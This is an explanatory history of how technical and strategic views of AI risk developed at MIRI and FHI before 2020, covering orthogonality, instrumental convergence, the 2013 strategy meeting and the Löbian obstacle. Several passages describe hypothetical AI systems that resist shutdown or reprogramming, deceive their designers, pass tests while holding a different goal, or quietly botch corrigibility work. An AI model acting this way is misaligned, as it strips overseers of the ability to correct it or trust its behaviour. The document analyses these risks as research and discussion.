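# How the technical-first and strategic views of AI risk took shape before 2020

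## The question that divided early thinking about AI risk

Between about 2000 and 2019, a small number of researchers developed most of the vocabulary for discussing the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Many of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, or the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. Their main concern was superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. They thought it might pose an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

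Two questions run through early work on AI risk. The technical question is how people can build a very capable AI system so that it reliably pursues good goals. Researchers now call this the alignment problem; MIRI for many years used the term "Friendly AI". The strategic question is what must be true of the world for people to build and use such systems well. This includes who builds them, in what order, under how much competition, and with what institutions around them.

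Two simple cases show that the questions are distinct. A laboratory with no rivals, no deadline and an entirely benevolent staff would still have to find out how to give a machine the goals they intend. Another laboratory might already have a method that works, but if using it added a year to development and a competitor was six months behind, the staff might not use it even if they knew they should.

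The technical-first view holds that the main obstacle to a good outcome is not knowing how to build safe advanced AI, so research on this should come first. The strategic view holds that the outcome also depends on actors, incentives, timing and institutions, which need research of their own. Both names are retrospective. Someone who takes the strategic view can still think the technical problem is large, and many people held both views to some degree. Disagreements were mostly about what the next researcher should study and what the next donation should fund.

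### Two institutes and an offshoot

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist who did most to define the Friendly AI problem, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky examined that assumption and concluded it was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the question of what goals such a machine would have. The change was gradual, and MIRI's *2013 in Review* lists his *Creating Friendly AI*, from 2001, among his early studies of the problem.

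For its first four years, the institute was effectively just Yudkowsky. It began to grow in 2004, and from 2006 until early 2013 it put most of its effort into outreach, such as the annual Singularity Summit. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. MIRI (2013) announced the new name and kept the old mission, "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". Read literally, this mission covers both questions, but in practice MIRI moved its priorities towards mathematical research that same year.

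Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute during that change. He was executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Nate Soares, who succeeded him, was still working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013. Soares says in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* that he wrote a dozen papers over the next year or so, six of them for MIRI's technical agenda.

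The Oxford institute had a broader subject from the start. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, who gave the university more than £70 million that year. Only a small portion went to FHI, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, an account of Bostrom and the institute. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), after it closed in April 2024. He recalls that the institute had an initial term of three years and, early on, only three salaried researchers besides its director. Its first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement. AI was one of the risks that most worried its members, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research.

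That changed after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and its chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). While he was writing it, FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey. Governance work followed in 2017, when Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics who had studied why war has declined, joined to set up the Governance of AI Program. Sandberg gives the strategic view as the reason, saying that even a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough because putting it into practice was a separate set of problems. Dafoe published a research agenda for the new field in 2018. His group became FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left the university and became independent as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

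Staff lists and joint papers do not support a neat division between a technical Berkeley and a strategic Oxford. Armstrong had attended a MIRI workshop on decision theory in 2010, before FHI hired him, and Dewey, as a MIRI research associate, had written about how a machine might learn values. FHI hosted a MIRI workshop in November 2013. Soares, Yudkowsky and Armstrong helped write a 2015 paper on corrigibility, the property of a system that lets people correct it. Dafoe included the difficulty of safety among the questions for his governance group.

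In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), Dafoe said that interest in AI strategy grew from the same concern as interest in AI safety but lagged it by about two years. He explained that AI researchers saw the problem first because they were closer to the technology than social scientists and policymakers were. This is an insider's impression of how a research community grew in the mid-2010s. It explains less about Bostrom, who is not an AI researcher and whose 2014 book dealt with both questions.

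### Three shared premises

Yudkowsky's change of mind about intelligence and morality rested on an idea that Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Better planning would make the machine better at counting sand without giving it a reason to care about the people on the beach.

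A natural objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that even if such truths exist and any fully rational agent would grasp them and be moved to act, a machine might lack the faculty this takes and still be superb at planning, which is what would make it powerful. He accepts some limits on the thesis. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long.

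In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version. He argued that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical theoretical constructions and as physical machines. This possibility is enough to undermine the hope that intelligence automatically brings morality, but it doesn't establish how likely a bad goal is. Bostrom needs a further claim to address that likelihood, and he makes it more cautiously. He argues that a machine that values only the decimals of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. Much of the technical-first case depends on this claim.

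The idea that even a machine built only to count sand would be dangerous is known as instrumental convergence, and it goes back to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro (2008) began with a robot built to play chess. Without special precautions, he argued, such a robot will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It will resist being turned off even if its designers gave it no fear of death. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarized the reasoning: if the goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, the robot should try to stay on. By the same logic, it should resist being reprogrammed to play draughts, because it would then play less chess.

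Bostrom generalised the argument. Some intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal, so agents with very different final goals are likely to share them. He lists five such aims, which are to stay in existence, keep one's present goals, become more intelligent, improve one's technology and gain resources. Even an agent with a limited final goal may keep acquiring resources. He imagines a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep counting them, since each check makes success very slightly more certain. Unless another action has a higher expected value, it will keep checking and acquiring the means to check.

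Bostrom also gives reasons why an agent might depart from the pattern. It might alter its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. It might not find expansion worthwhile if equally powerful rivals had already taken the available resources. Omohundro claimed only that the tendencies appear unless designers counteract them. Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, raised a deeper doubt in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which criticised the assumption that advanced AI must take the form of an agent. According to Sandberg's summary, Drexler showed that in many situations there is little need for a system with goals of its own. The argument about the chess robot applies to fewer machines if engineers can do without such systems.

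Orthogonality and instrumental convergence together imply that a machine's good behaviour would be weak evidence about what it will do when it has more power, and this conclusion troubled both institutes most. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation brings it more digits. Once it expects to get more digits by destroying people, it has a reason to do so, even though its goal hasn't changed.

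The third premise, the intelligence explosion, concerns how quickly a machine might gain that power. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, a hopeful attitude close to that of the Singularity Institute's founders in 2000.

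The premise holds only if the gains from each round of AI improving AI outpace the growing difficulty of the next. Suppose an AI system needs twelve months to design its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as the system that designed it. If every design task is equally hard, the steps take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and the total approaches 24 months but never passes it. If each design task is instead twice as hard as the one before, every step takes twelve months, and progress is steady rather than explosive. If the difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows down.

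Yudkowsky took up Good's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), treating it as a problem about growth. He asked how much a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, and called this an open problem. He also asked whether an explosion would happen inside one system or across many. MIRI's review of 2013 classed this work as "strategy research" rather than Friendly AI theory.

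That classification suggests why shared premises did not produce a shared programme. If an intelligence explosion is possible, an error in the goals of the first powerful system may leave no time for a second attempt, which is a reason to work out the theory in advance. A small lead might also become an enormous one, which is a reason to study who is likely to be ahead and how rivals will behave. Orthogonality can also support either approach. Until somebody learns how to put good goals into a machine, the builders' good intentions do not help, so one may think it matters little who the builders are. Once somebody does learn, the method will work for bad goals as well, so it matters a great deal who the builders are.

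The strategic view could also draw on dangers that need none of these premises. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the algorithms of 2018, given more data, sensors and computing power, might be enough to make universal surveillance possible or reveal the positions of submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Someone persuaded by that had grounds to study governance even if they rejected those premises. But people who accepted orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the intelligence explosion still disagreed about what to work on, so the disagreement did not depend on doubts about superintelligence.

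## The argument that alignment is the core difficulty and that theory must come first

MIRI's case for putting theory first comes mainly from two texts. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted the first for a volume on global catastrophic risks, and Oxford University Press published it as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). When he wrote the draft, he could find no major work on the subject to cite. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote the second, MIRI's technical research agenda, as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and later revised it as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, with the same argument in milder wording. They first called it crucial that "the theory come first" in safety-critical work, but in the revision they ask this only of "certain theoretical insights".

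The argument in the two texts has five steps, though neither text lists them. First, a superintelligence with almost any goal would have reasons to act against people. Second, passing tests does not show how a machine will behave once it is far more capable. Third, its builders can therefore be confident only if they have a formal account of the problem they want it to solve. Fourth, ordinary AI research will probably not produce that account in time. Fifth, people cannot safely leave the work to the machines, because they would need the account to trust the result.

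Soares and Fallenstein see three challenges in building an aligned system. Its makers must design an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals they give it. They must find a way to specify beneficial goals. And because early versions will contain mistakes, they must ensure that the agent helps them correct it. Solving one doesn't solve the others. An agent that pursued its goals with perfect reliability would be a disaster if the goals were wrong and it resisted correction.

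### Why a capable machine would work against people

The case begins with orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Soares and Fallenstein add that people are already using resources that a superintelligence could use, so almost any goal would give it a reason to take those resources and to deceive anyone who might stop it. They do not expect it to share, because a machine would not have a sense of fairness by default, any more than it would have a lust for power.

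A machine could understand its designers' intentions and not care about them. This answers the common objection that such an intelligent machine would surely know what its designers meant. If asked to cure cancer, it might steal resources, cover the land with robotic laboratories and kidnap people to experiment on, while understanding that nobody wanted this. Soares and Fallenstein compare the case to contraception. People know that sex evolved to be pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but this knowledge does not turn them against contraceptives. Designers therefore have to build in the motivation to follow their intentions as well as the ability to understand them.

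Yudkowsky pictures humanity as a tiny circle on a map of all possible minds, and he suggests that two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. This is a good reason not to assume that a machine will resemble a human. Like Armstrong's argument, it leaves open how likely a bad goal is, because engineers choose designs they expect to like rather than picking them at random.

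So the case depends on how easily a well-meaning programmer can give a machine the wrong goal. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a programmer who trains a machine on many scenes of happy people, labelled good, and of people suffering needlessly, labelled bad. The simplest rule that fits these examples may be that human-shaped things should look happy, and a machine that learns this rule may start making cheap animatronic dolls that smile. The example shows how the error could arise, but not how often it would.

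Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned in 2012 whether advanced AI needed to pursue goals. His example was Google Maps, which finds a good route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. He called such a system a tool, in contrast to an agent that carries out its own plans, and he thought the institute had neglected the distinction. If advanced AI systems were tools, much of the pressure towards deception and self-preservation might never arise. Drexler later raised similar doubts about agents.

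The tool objection is strong where a person can check the answer. A driver can see on the map that a route ends in a lake. Someone who asks for a cure for a disease and receives ten thousand pages of chemistry cannot tell what following the instructions would do. They have to trust that the program selected a plan that does what they wanted, which brings back much of the original problem. Owners also have reasons to turn tools into agents. A firm that trades shares by computer would lose most of the benefit if a person had to approve every trade.

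### What a successful test leaves open

A machine with a bad goal might pass every test its makers gave it. Soares and Fallenstein introduce the problem with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs through repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm found a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant, so people who had tested it only in simulation would have had no warning.

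Yudkowsky made a similar point with a story about tanks. Researchers trained a neural network to detect tanks hidden among trees, and it did well on photographs held back for testing but failed the army's own tests. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without came from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the story may be apocryphal, but said such failures are a real concern for people who build neural networks. He thought they were especially dangerous because the system appears to work as long as its context stays the same.

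Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who read a draft, objected that the analogy did not apply to reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in general. He recommended a two-layer design. The system would learn to recognise happiness from people's expressions of agreement, and the happiness it recognised would then reinforce its actions. This design makes the system's goal depend on continued human feedback, which the tank classifier never had. But it still relies on people to notice when the system has learned to recognise something other than happiness.

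Yudkowsky had to defend his view of testing in October 2013, at a meeting Karnofsky called about MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) published the transcript. Muehlhauser took part, as did Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, a researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Steinhardt and Amodei doubted much of MIRI's approach.

Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky distrusted all statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky replied that he accepted exactly what they guarantee. If 1,000 independent draws from the same barrel had produced no failure, he would accept that the next draw had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives 1 in 1,002 if one starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. But the calculation doesn't apply to a draw from a different barrel. A system that has behaved well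 10,000 times in simulation is drawing from a different barrel when it acts in the real world, even more so if it has also become far more intelligent.

His example was a machine that aims to produce smiles, although its makers think it aims to make people happy. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, so that is what it does in every test. Once it can cover the world with smiley faces, it does that instead.

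Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional machine. He argued that the world changes all the time, so a system whose behaviour rested on such a shallow pattern would break down long before it reached superintelligence. Amodei suggested that many machines capable of ending the world might first make some crippling mistake about how the world works, in which case safety and competence would tend to go together. Yudkowsky thought the error lay with the programmers instead. The machine in his example can tell a smile from happiness, but its programmers are mistaken about it because they have observed its behaviour and do not know its goal.

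He explained the difference by contrasting beliefs with values. If a machine believes that objects fall upwards, its predictions fail and it can discover the mistake because, in his words, reality "bites back". If someone altered a tenth of the machine's values, nothing in its experience would reveal the error, even with the other nine-tenths intact. He therefore argued that a machine could work without being safe, though he agreed that it had to work to be safe.

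Karnofsky asked whether there was really no natural difference between what makes people say "yay" and what a reasonable person would call flourishing. Amodei thought there was a difference, and noted that very different things happen in the brain of a crack addict and the brain of someone living a fulfilled life. Yudkowsky answered that a machine trying to predict human approval would also have to learn all the ways of fooling people, since those produce approval too. He said the machine might be able to work out what flourishing is, but would have no practical reason to unless it already cared about flourishing.

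Steinhardt and Amodei were persuasive about crude systems, which tend to fail in obvious ways. Their confidence about advanced ones depended on dangerous errors showing up while people could still correct them. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually worsening AI disasters, but he expected the most serious problems to appear only after a machine had begun to improve itself.

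### What a formal account would add

If testing is not enough, builders need to know why their system should behave well. Soares and Fallenstein divided this knowledge into two parts, which are exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. The second part requires a design, but they thought researchers could already begin defining the problem in 2014.

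Yudkowsky had drawn a similar lesson from engineering. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program multiplies numbers correctly, yet engineers make reliable chips that multiply because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer does not have to predict how much any possible structure will carry, only to design one bridge that will carry at least 30 tons. Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers would instead add one working algorithm to another until the whole became intelligent, without understanding how it worked. He thought the danger came from researchers who wrongly believed that their machine would be friendly, since ignorance was not fatal in people who recognised it.

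The agenda's main illustration is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that Johann Maelzel exhibited. Poe compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argued that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the position, and even if one did, the opponent's reply would not. Poe was right that the Turk was a fraud, since it had a person hidden inside, but he was wrong to conclude that no mere mechanism could play chess.

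In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal way for a machine to choose a chess move. The machine starts from the current position and lists every legal move, then every reply to each move, and continues until every line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards from the ends of this game tree, giving each position the value of the best available move if it is the machine's turn, or of the move that is worst for the machine if it is the opponent's. Once these values reach the current position, they show which move is best.

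The full tree is far too large for any computer to build, so chess programs use shortcuts, such as counting the pieces a few moves ahead. A programmer who understands the full tree knows what a shortcut should approximate and can judge whether it is a good one. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of general intelligence that would serve the same purpose as Shannon's work on chess.

Chess was an easier case in two respects. Its rules define checkmate, so Shannon could take the goal for granted, whereas nobody has an equivalent definition of human interests. A chess programmer can also safely learn from mistakes, since a bad shortcut loses only a game. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that application has often come before theory in other fields, but they argue that this is unacceptable when mistakes can kill people.

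Some people who shared the concern doubted that such an account was possible. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee friendliness in an advanced AI system, and looked for ways to make it more likely. Their objection counts against a promise of certainty, which MIRI's researchers did not quite make. Soares and Fallenstein ask for justified confidence. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that he hoped to prove theorems about a machine's reasoning, above all the process by which it rewrites itself, and not about how it would interact with the outside world, which is too uncertain.

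He wanted proof there because errors accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the machine's goals, the chance that the goals survive 1,000 rewrites is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Probabilistic reasoning that usually works may be good enough for most of what a machine does, but even a small chance of failure at each rewrite makes corruption almost certain over enough rewrites.

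Steinhardt drew the opposite lesson from the complexity of advanced systems, expecting less from formal proof and more from statistical methods as systems and their surroundings became more complicated. Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers prove some properties, test others and install spare hardware. Steinhardt objected that space is a simple environment with little in it. Yudkowsky did not believe that statistical testing could justify even 90 per cent confidence in a superintelligence.

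### Whether developers can add safety later

The people at the 2013 meeting also disagreed about when safety has to become part of a design. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of going to a careless project thirty years later with results that would make its AI safe. He thought the developers would have to work with a high level of concern from the start. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about a system's behaviour choose a very different architecture from those who only want to solve a problem with as little effort as possible. He expected the fastest route to general AI to be a clumsy combination of machine learning and narrow programs, which nobody would choose for its safety.

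Amodei asked at what level this began to matter. He gave the example of Google using statistical learning to build a vision system as good as a human's, without anybody being able to say exactly what was happening inside it. Would it be unsafe to put this system into a friendly AI? Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to do so, provided people understood the learning algorithm itself. He was fairly relaxed about parts that only form beliefs, but worried about parts that choose actions, especially actions that modify the system. He thought developers could reuse components from a careless project in a careful design, but probably could not impose a careful design on a finished system that lacked one.

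This position is more moderate than demanding a proof for every component, and it allows much of the machine learning that Amodei had in mind. The remaining dispute was about the part of a system that directs everything else.

Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Building it in from the start takes the least technical work, in his view, but much more outreach, presumably because developers have to accept the method before they begin. If he was right, MIRI's preference for safety from the ground up reduced the mathematical work but required more persuasion. MIRI could avoid that persuasion only if it, or a group that already shared its concerns, built the AI. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky expects a project of roughly this kind, though he does not insist that it be MIRI's own.

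### Why ordinary research might not supply the theory in time

Soares and Fallenstein agree that AI researchers could develop the necessary theory as they go along. But they worry that imperfect methods may be good enough to produce a superintelligence and still not good enough to align one. If so, researchers could build a dangerous machine without first understanding the theory.

This worry guided their choice of problems. They wanted problems that were concrete enough for immediate progress, that few other people were studying, and that normal AI research might not solve. They also wanted problems that focused on aligning systems rather than making them more intelligent, and that people could not safely leave to machines. They considered program verification (using proofs to show that software meets its specification) crucial for reliable systems, but left it out because an active community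 was already working on it. These criteria led them to six topics, including decision theory and reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical facts.

A problem can be tractable without being important. Soares and Fallenstein accept that most of the work of aligning a real system will be difficult or impossible to begin until someone has a working design. But they argue that a better understanding of the problems facing any advanced system will be useful whether such systems arrive in ten years or a hundred. This is plausible to the extent that future systems resemble the idealised agents in the theory.

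Some readers told Soares and Fallenstein that decision theory sounded more like general AI research than alignment research. The two conceded that progress on it might make intelligent systems easier to build, which is in tension with their wish for problems focused on alignment. They replied that it would help aligned systems more, making them "drastically easier" to design ("markedly easier" in the revision), but offered no way to compare the two effects.

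Steinhardt was more optimistic about ordinary research because companies have an incentive to do some of the same work. He argued that as people want machines to do more complicated things, they will need ways to specify goals that nobody can write out by hand. He described research in which a person drives a vehicle and a program infers what the driver values, such as smooth surfaces, good grip and staying on the road. Yudkowsky pointed out that the programmers had already defined the types of road, so the program only had to work out how the driver ranked them and did not have to form the concept of slipperiness for itself.

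When Steinhardt admitted that he knew of nobody working on the general version of this problem, Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in thirty years. Less than ten years later, commercial developers started training language models on people's judgements of their answers, so Steinhardt was right that commercial incentives would push research in this direction. But Yudkowsky's main concern was a machine able to deceive the people judging it, and success with weaker systems doesn't show that the method would work on such a machine.

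Soares and Fallenstein also considered that their work might prove irrelevant, but they thought failing to prepare was the greater risk. In the first version, they attributed reluctance to start early to a bias against wasted effort. Their argument is a good reason to prepare rather than do nothing, but a weaker reason to choose their agenda over other work on the same danger, including research on strategy.

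### What people cannot hand over to machines

Soares and Fallenstein expect early smarter-than-human systems to do much of the work on later ones. They make an exception for work that people must understand before they can trust the systems helping them. Computer vision is safe to delegate, because a machine with almost any goal has a reason to see well. But a machine with an incentive to manipulate its programmers also has an incentive to do a bad job of designing machines that accept correction, and to hide that it has done so.

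Even an honest machine needs a well-defined task. Soares and Fallenstein contrast asking for better approximations to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence, with asking for good ways to change how confident one is. Someone who knew no probability theory could make only the vaguer request and would have trouble telling whether the answer was good.

People might instead try an indirect approach: build a system that makes good enough decisions, confine it to subjects on which they trust it, and ask it to work out how humans would have wanted it to make decisions. Soares and Fallenstein reply that nobody yet knew enough to do even this. Researchers can delegate without a complete theory, but they must understand the obstacles well enough to be confident that the system is doing what they asked.

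How far this argument applies depends on how well people can check the results. Anyone with a reliable checker can verify a mathematical proof without trusting its source. Yudkowsky himself said in the 2013 conversation that if one part of a system only has to supply such proofs, nobody needs to care what produces them, as long as it is not a hostile superintelligence that can break out and destroy the rest.

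If a machine runs an alignment experiment with an agreed measure of success, people can repeat the experiment to check the result. It is much harder to check a machine's advice about whether that measure captures what people care about, or whether a more powerful system will be safe. Good experimental results would show that machines can speed up alignment research, but not that people can rely on such advice, especially if it comes from a system that understands the subject better than people do and has a reason to mislead them.

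Yudkowsky also considered leaving the problem to people with enhanced intelligence. He said he would be pleasantly surprised if they built a friendly AI before anyone built another kind, but he expected enhancement to take too long because evolution did not design the human brain to be modified. He compared upgrading the brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the aeroplane. If people put off work on friendly AI and AI then arrived before enhancement, they would have nothing ready.

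### Yudkowsky's strategic reason for technical work

The same chapter sorts strategies by how many people must cooperate for them to work. A unanimous strategy fails if even a few people refuse. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large group, such as a country's voters, to act in a particular way. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a specific task. Yudkowsky wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is difficult, but vastly easier than bringing about a global political change. He reasoned that speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, while slowing down a dangerous one needs a majority and halting it altogether tends to need everyone.

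Which of these strategies can succeed depends on facts about AI that people cannot control. Majority action would be enough if no single AI system could do catastrophic damage and a majority of friendly systems could protect people from a few hostile ones. Governments could then require developers to publish their safety methods, or penalise those whose systems caused harm. Some developers would still make mistakes, but humanity would survive them.

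Yudkowsky thought a different situation more likely, which he called a first-mover effect. The first system to cross some threshold of self-improvement might be able to wipe out humanity if it were hostile, or protect humanity from later systems if it were friendly. He cited the human species as a precedent, since it was only slightly ahead of the chimpanzees and still ended up with all the technology. A local strategy could then work, because one project would have to succeed only once. He also described a hopeless situation, in which one hostile system could destroy humanity, no friendly system could prevent it, and someone would eventually build a hostile system if people kept building AI.

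He admitted that he could not calculate the probability of a sharp jump in intelligence, although he considered it the dominant possibility. He argued that it was the right case to prepare for even under uncertainty, because a plan that assumes slow growth fails catastrophically if there is a sharp jump. Technical work to prepare for a jump would still be useful if growth was slow, because people could then switch to making most AI systems friendly.

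In a series of blog posts in 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate at FHI, disputed the sharp jump. MIRI later published his exchange with Yudkowsky as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was the participants' word for a sudden leap through self-improvement. Hanson accepted that machines might bring much faster growth, but he expected it to spread through the economy. He argued that most innovations are small, come from many people and firms, and pass from one to another, so a single project would depend on what everyone else was learning and would be unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world.

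Yudkowsky wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that a well-designed mind would need much less data and computation than a human mind. He thought it could get what it needed from a small group of programmers acting as teachers, and later from a large supply of electronic data, without relying on the wider economy. Much of his disagreement with Hanson was about whether an advanced machine would get its power from general skill in thinking or from a large stock of particular knowledge. Past economic growth was some evidence for Hanson's view, but neither of them could point to a machine that had improved itself in the way Yudkowsky described.

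If Hanson was right, the case for putting theory first is much weaker. There would probably be many advanced systems and more time to observe their failures, so developers would learn more from testing and institutions would have a chance to respond. Yudkowsky's argument for preparing anyway is also weaker than it looks, because researchers and money used to prepare for a sharp jump are not available to prepare for a slower transition.

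Even if Yudkowsky was right, the local strategy depends on more than theory. By his own account, the first attempt at a friendly AI has to succeed, and it has to come before any less careful project produces a powerful system. A careful project might learn from mathematics what to build, but whether it finishes first depends on how many rivals it has, how fast they are moving and how much of the danger they recognise.

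## The mathematical problems MIRI worked on, and how outsiders judged them

MIRI's researchers studied the mathematics of how an agent embedded in the world could reason, decide and modify itself reliably, and they called this work agent foundations. Shannon's game tree had shown how a computer with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess, and they wanted a comparable theory for intelligence. They usually asked what the right answer to a problem would be if computing power were no obstacle, and in several cases they found that nobody knew. They were not trying to write useful programs.

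Two problems in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda concern how an agent represents the world. In the standard ideal of learning, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, the learner observes the world from outside. Naturalized induction is the search for a similar ideal for a learner that is part of the world. Ontology identification is the problem of locating what a goal refers to in the machine's own model of the world. For example, a machine might have the goal of making diamond, defined as an arrangement of atoms, but model the world in terms of quantum physics.

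Four other problems, on self-trust, decisions, mathematical uncertainty and shutdown, are easier to explain with worked cases.

### Why a machine cannot simply trust its own reasoning

Yudkowsky wanted proofs about how a machine rewrites itself, because small risks of corruption add up over many rewrites. Such proofs are difficult when the new version is smarter than the old one, because if the old version could check what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be any smarter. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an artificial general that has to run an entire war. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys certain rules, but nobody can list the general's decisions in advance, so anyone who approves it must judge it by how well it reasons. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares studied how an agent could reason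 reliably about later versions of itself that are far more intelligent.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with Karnofsky as its executive director, published *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* in 2016. One reviewer mentions the simple case of an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Suppose it installs a new version only after proving that the new version will leave the file alone. The new version works the same way, and acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. The intended proof is that the new version acts only on what it has proved, that whatever it proves is true, and that the file is therefore safe.

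The difficult claim is that whatever the successor proves is true. Both versions reason in the same formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of proof. The old version needs T to prove "if T proves X, then X" for every statement X. This seems a modest requirement, since nobody would use T without believing its theorems.

But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only when T already proves X. So if T proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1. Everything follows from a contradiction, so T also proves that every possible successor is safe. The old version would then approve any successor, including one that deletes the file immediately.

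Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that T proves "if T proves X, then X", and let L be a sentence equivalent to "if T proves L, then X". Gödel's methods make it possible to construct such a sentence. The next steps all take place inside T:

1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then X", because this is equivalent to L.
2. T also proves that it proves L, because a proof is a finite object that T can check.
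3. From these two results T proves X, and by the original assumption X is true.
4. So if T proves L, then X. This is L itself, and the argument has now proved it in T.
5. T can check that proof as well, so it proves "T proves L", and X follows.

MIRI's researchers called the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle. One partial repair uses a series of theories instead of one. T1 consists of a starting theory, T0, plus the axiom "if T0 proves X, then X" for every sentence X. T2 is built from T1 in the same way, and T3 from T2. A system that reasons in T3 can approve a successor that reasons in T2, and so on down to T0, where the series ends. Each generation has to use a weaker theory than its parent, which is the opposite of what a self-improving machine needs.

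Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a version of this in 2015 inside HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs. An outside expert who reviewed it for Open Philanthropy thought it was the first general-purpose system of its kind to support a series of any chosen length. A longer series requires assuming that larger infinite sets exist. The reviewer estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the system on a program that updates itself, and apparently had not built the proof checker such a program would need.

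Another reviewer asked why one should not choose a long enough series and stop worrying. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that this helps in a sense, but said that MIRI did not expect anyone to build an AI out of theorem provers. He saw the obstacle as a symptom of a problem with the best available models of abstract reasoning, which failed when a reasoner had to reason about itself. He hoped that studying the failure would show what was wrong with the models.

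According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the strongest of the other repairs lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can make an agent procrastinate forever. Suppose a machine has to press a button on some day of its choosing. On Monday it proves that Tuesday's version will make sure the button is pressed, so it waits. Tuesday's version proves the same about Wednesday's, and so on, so the machine never presses the button.

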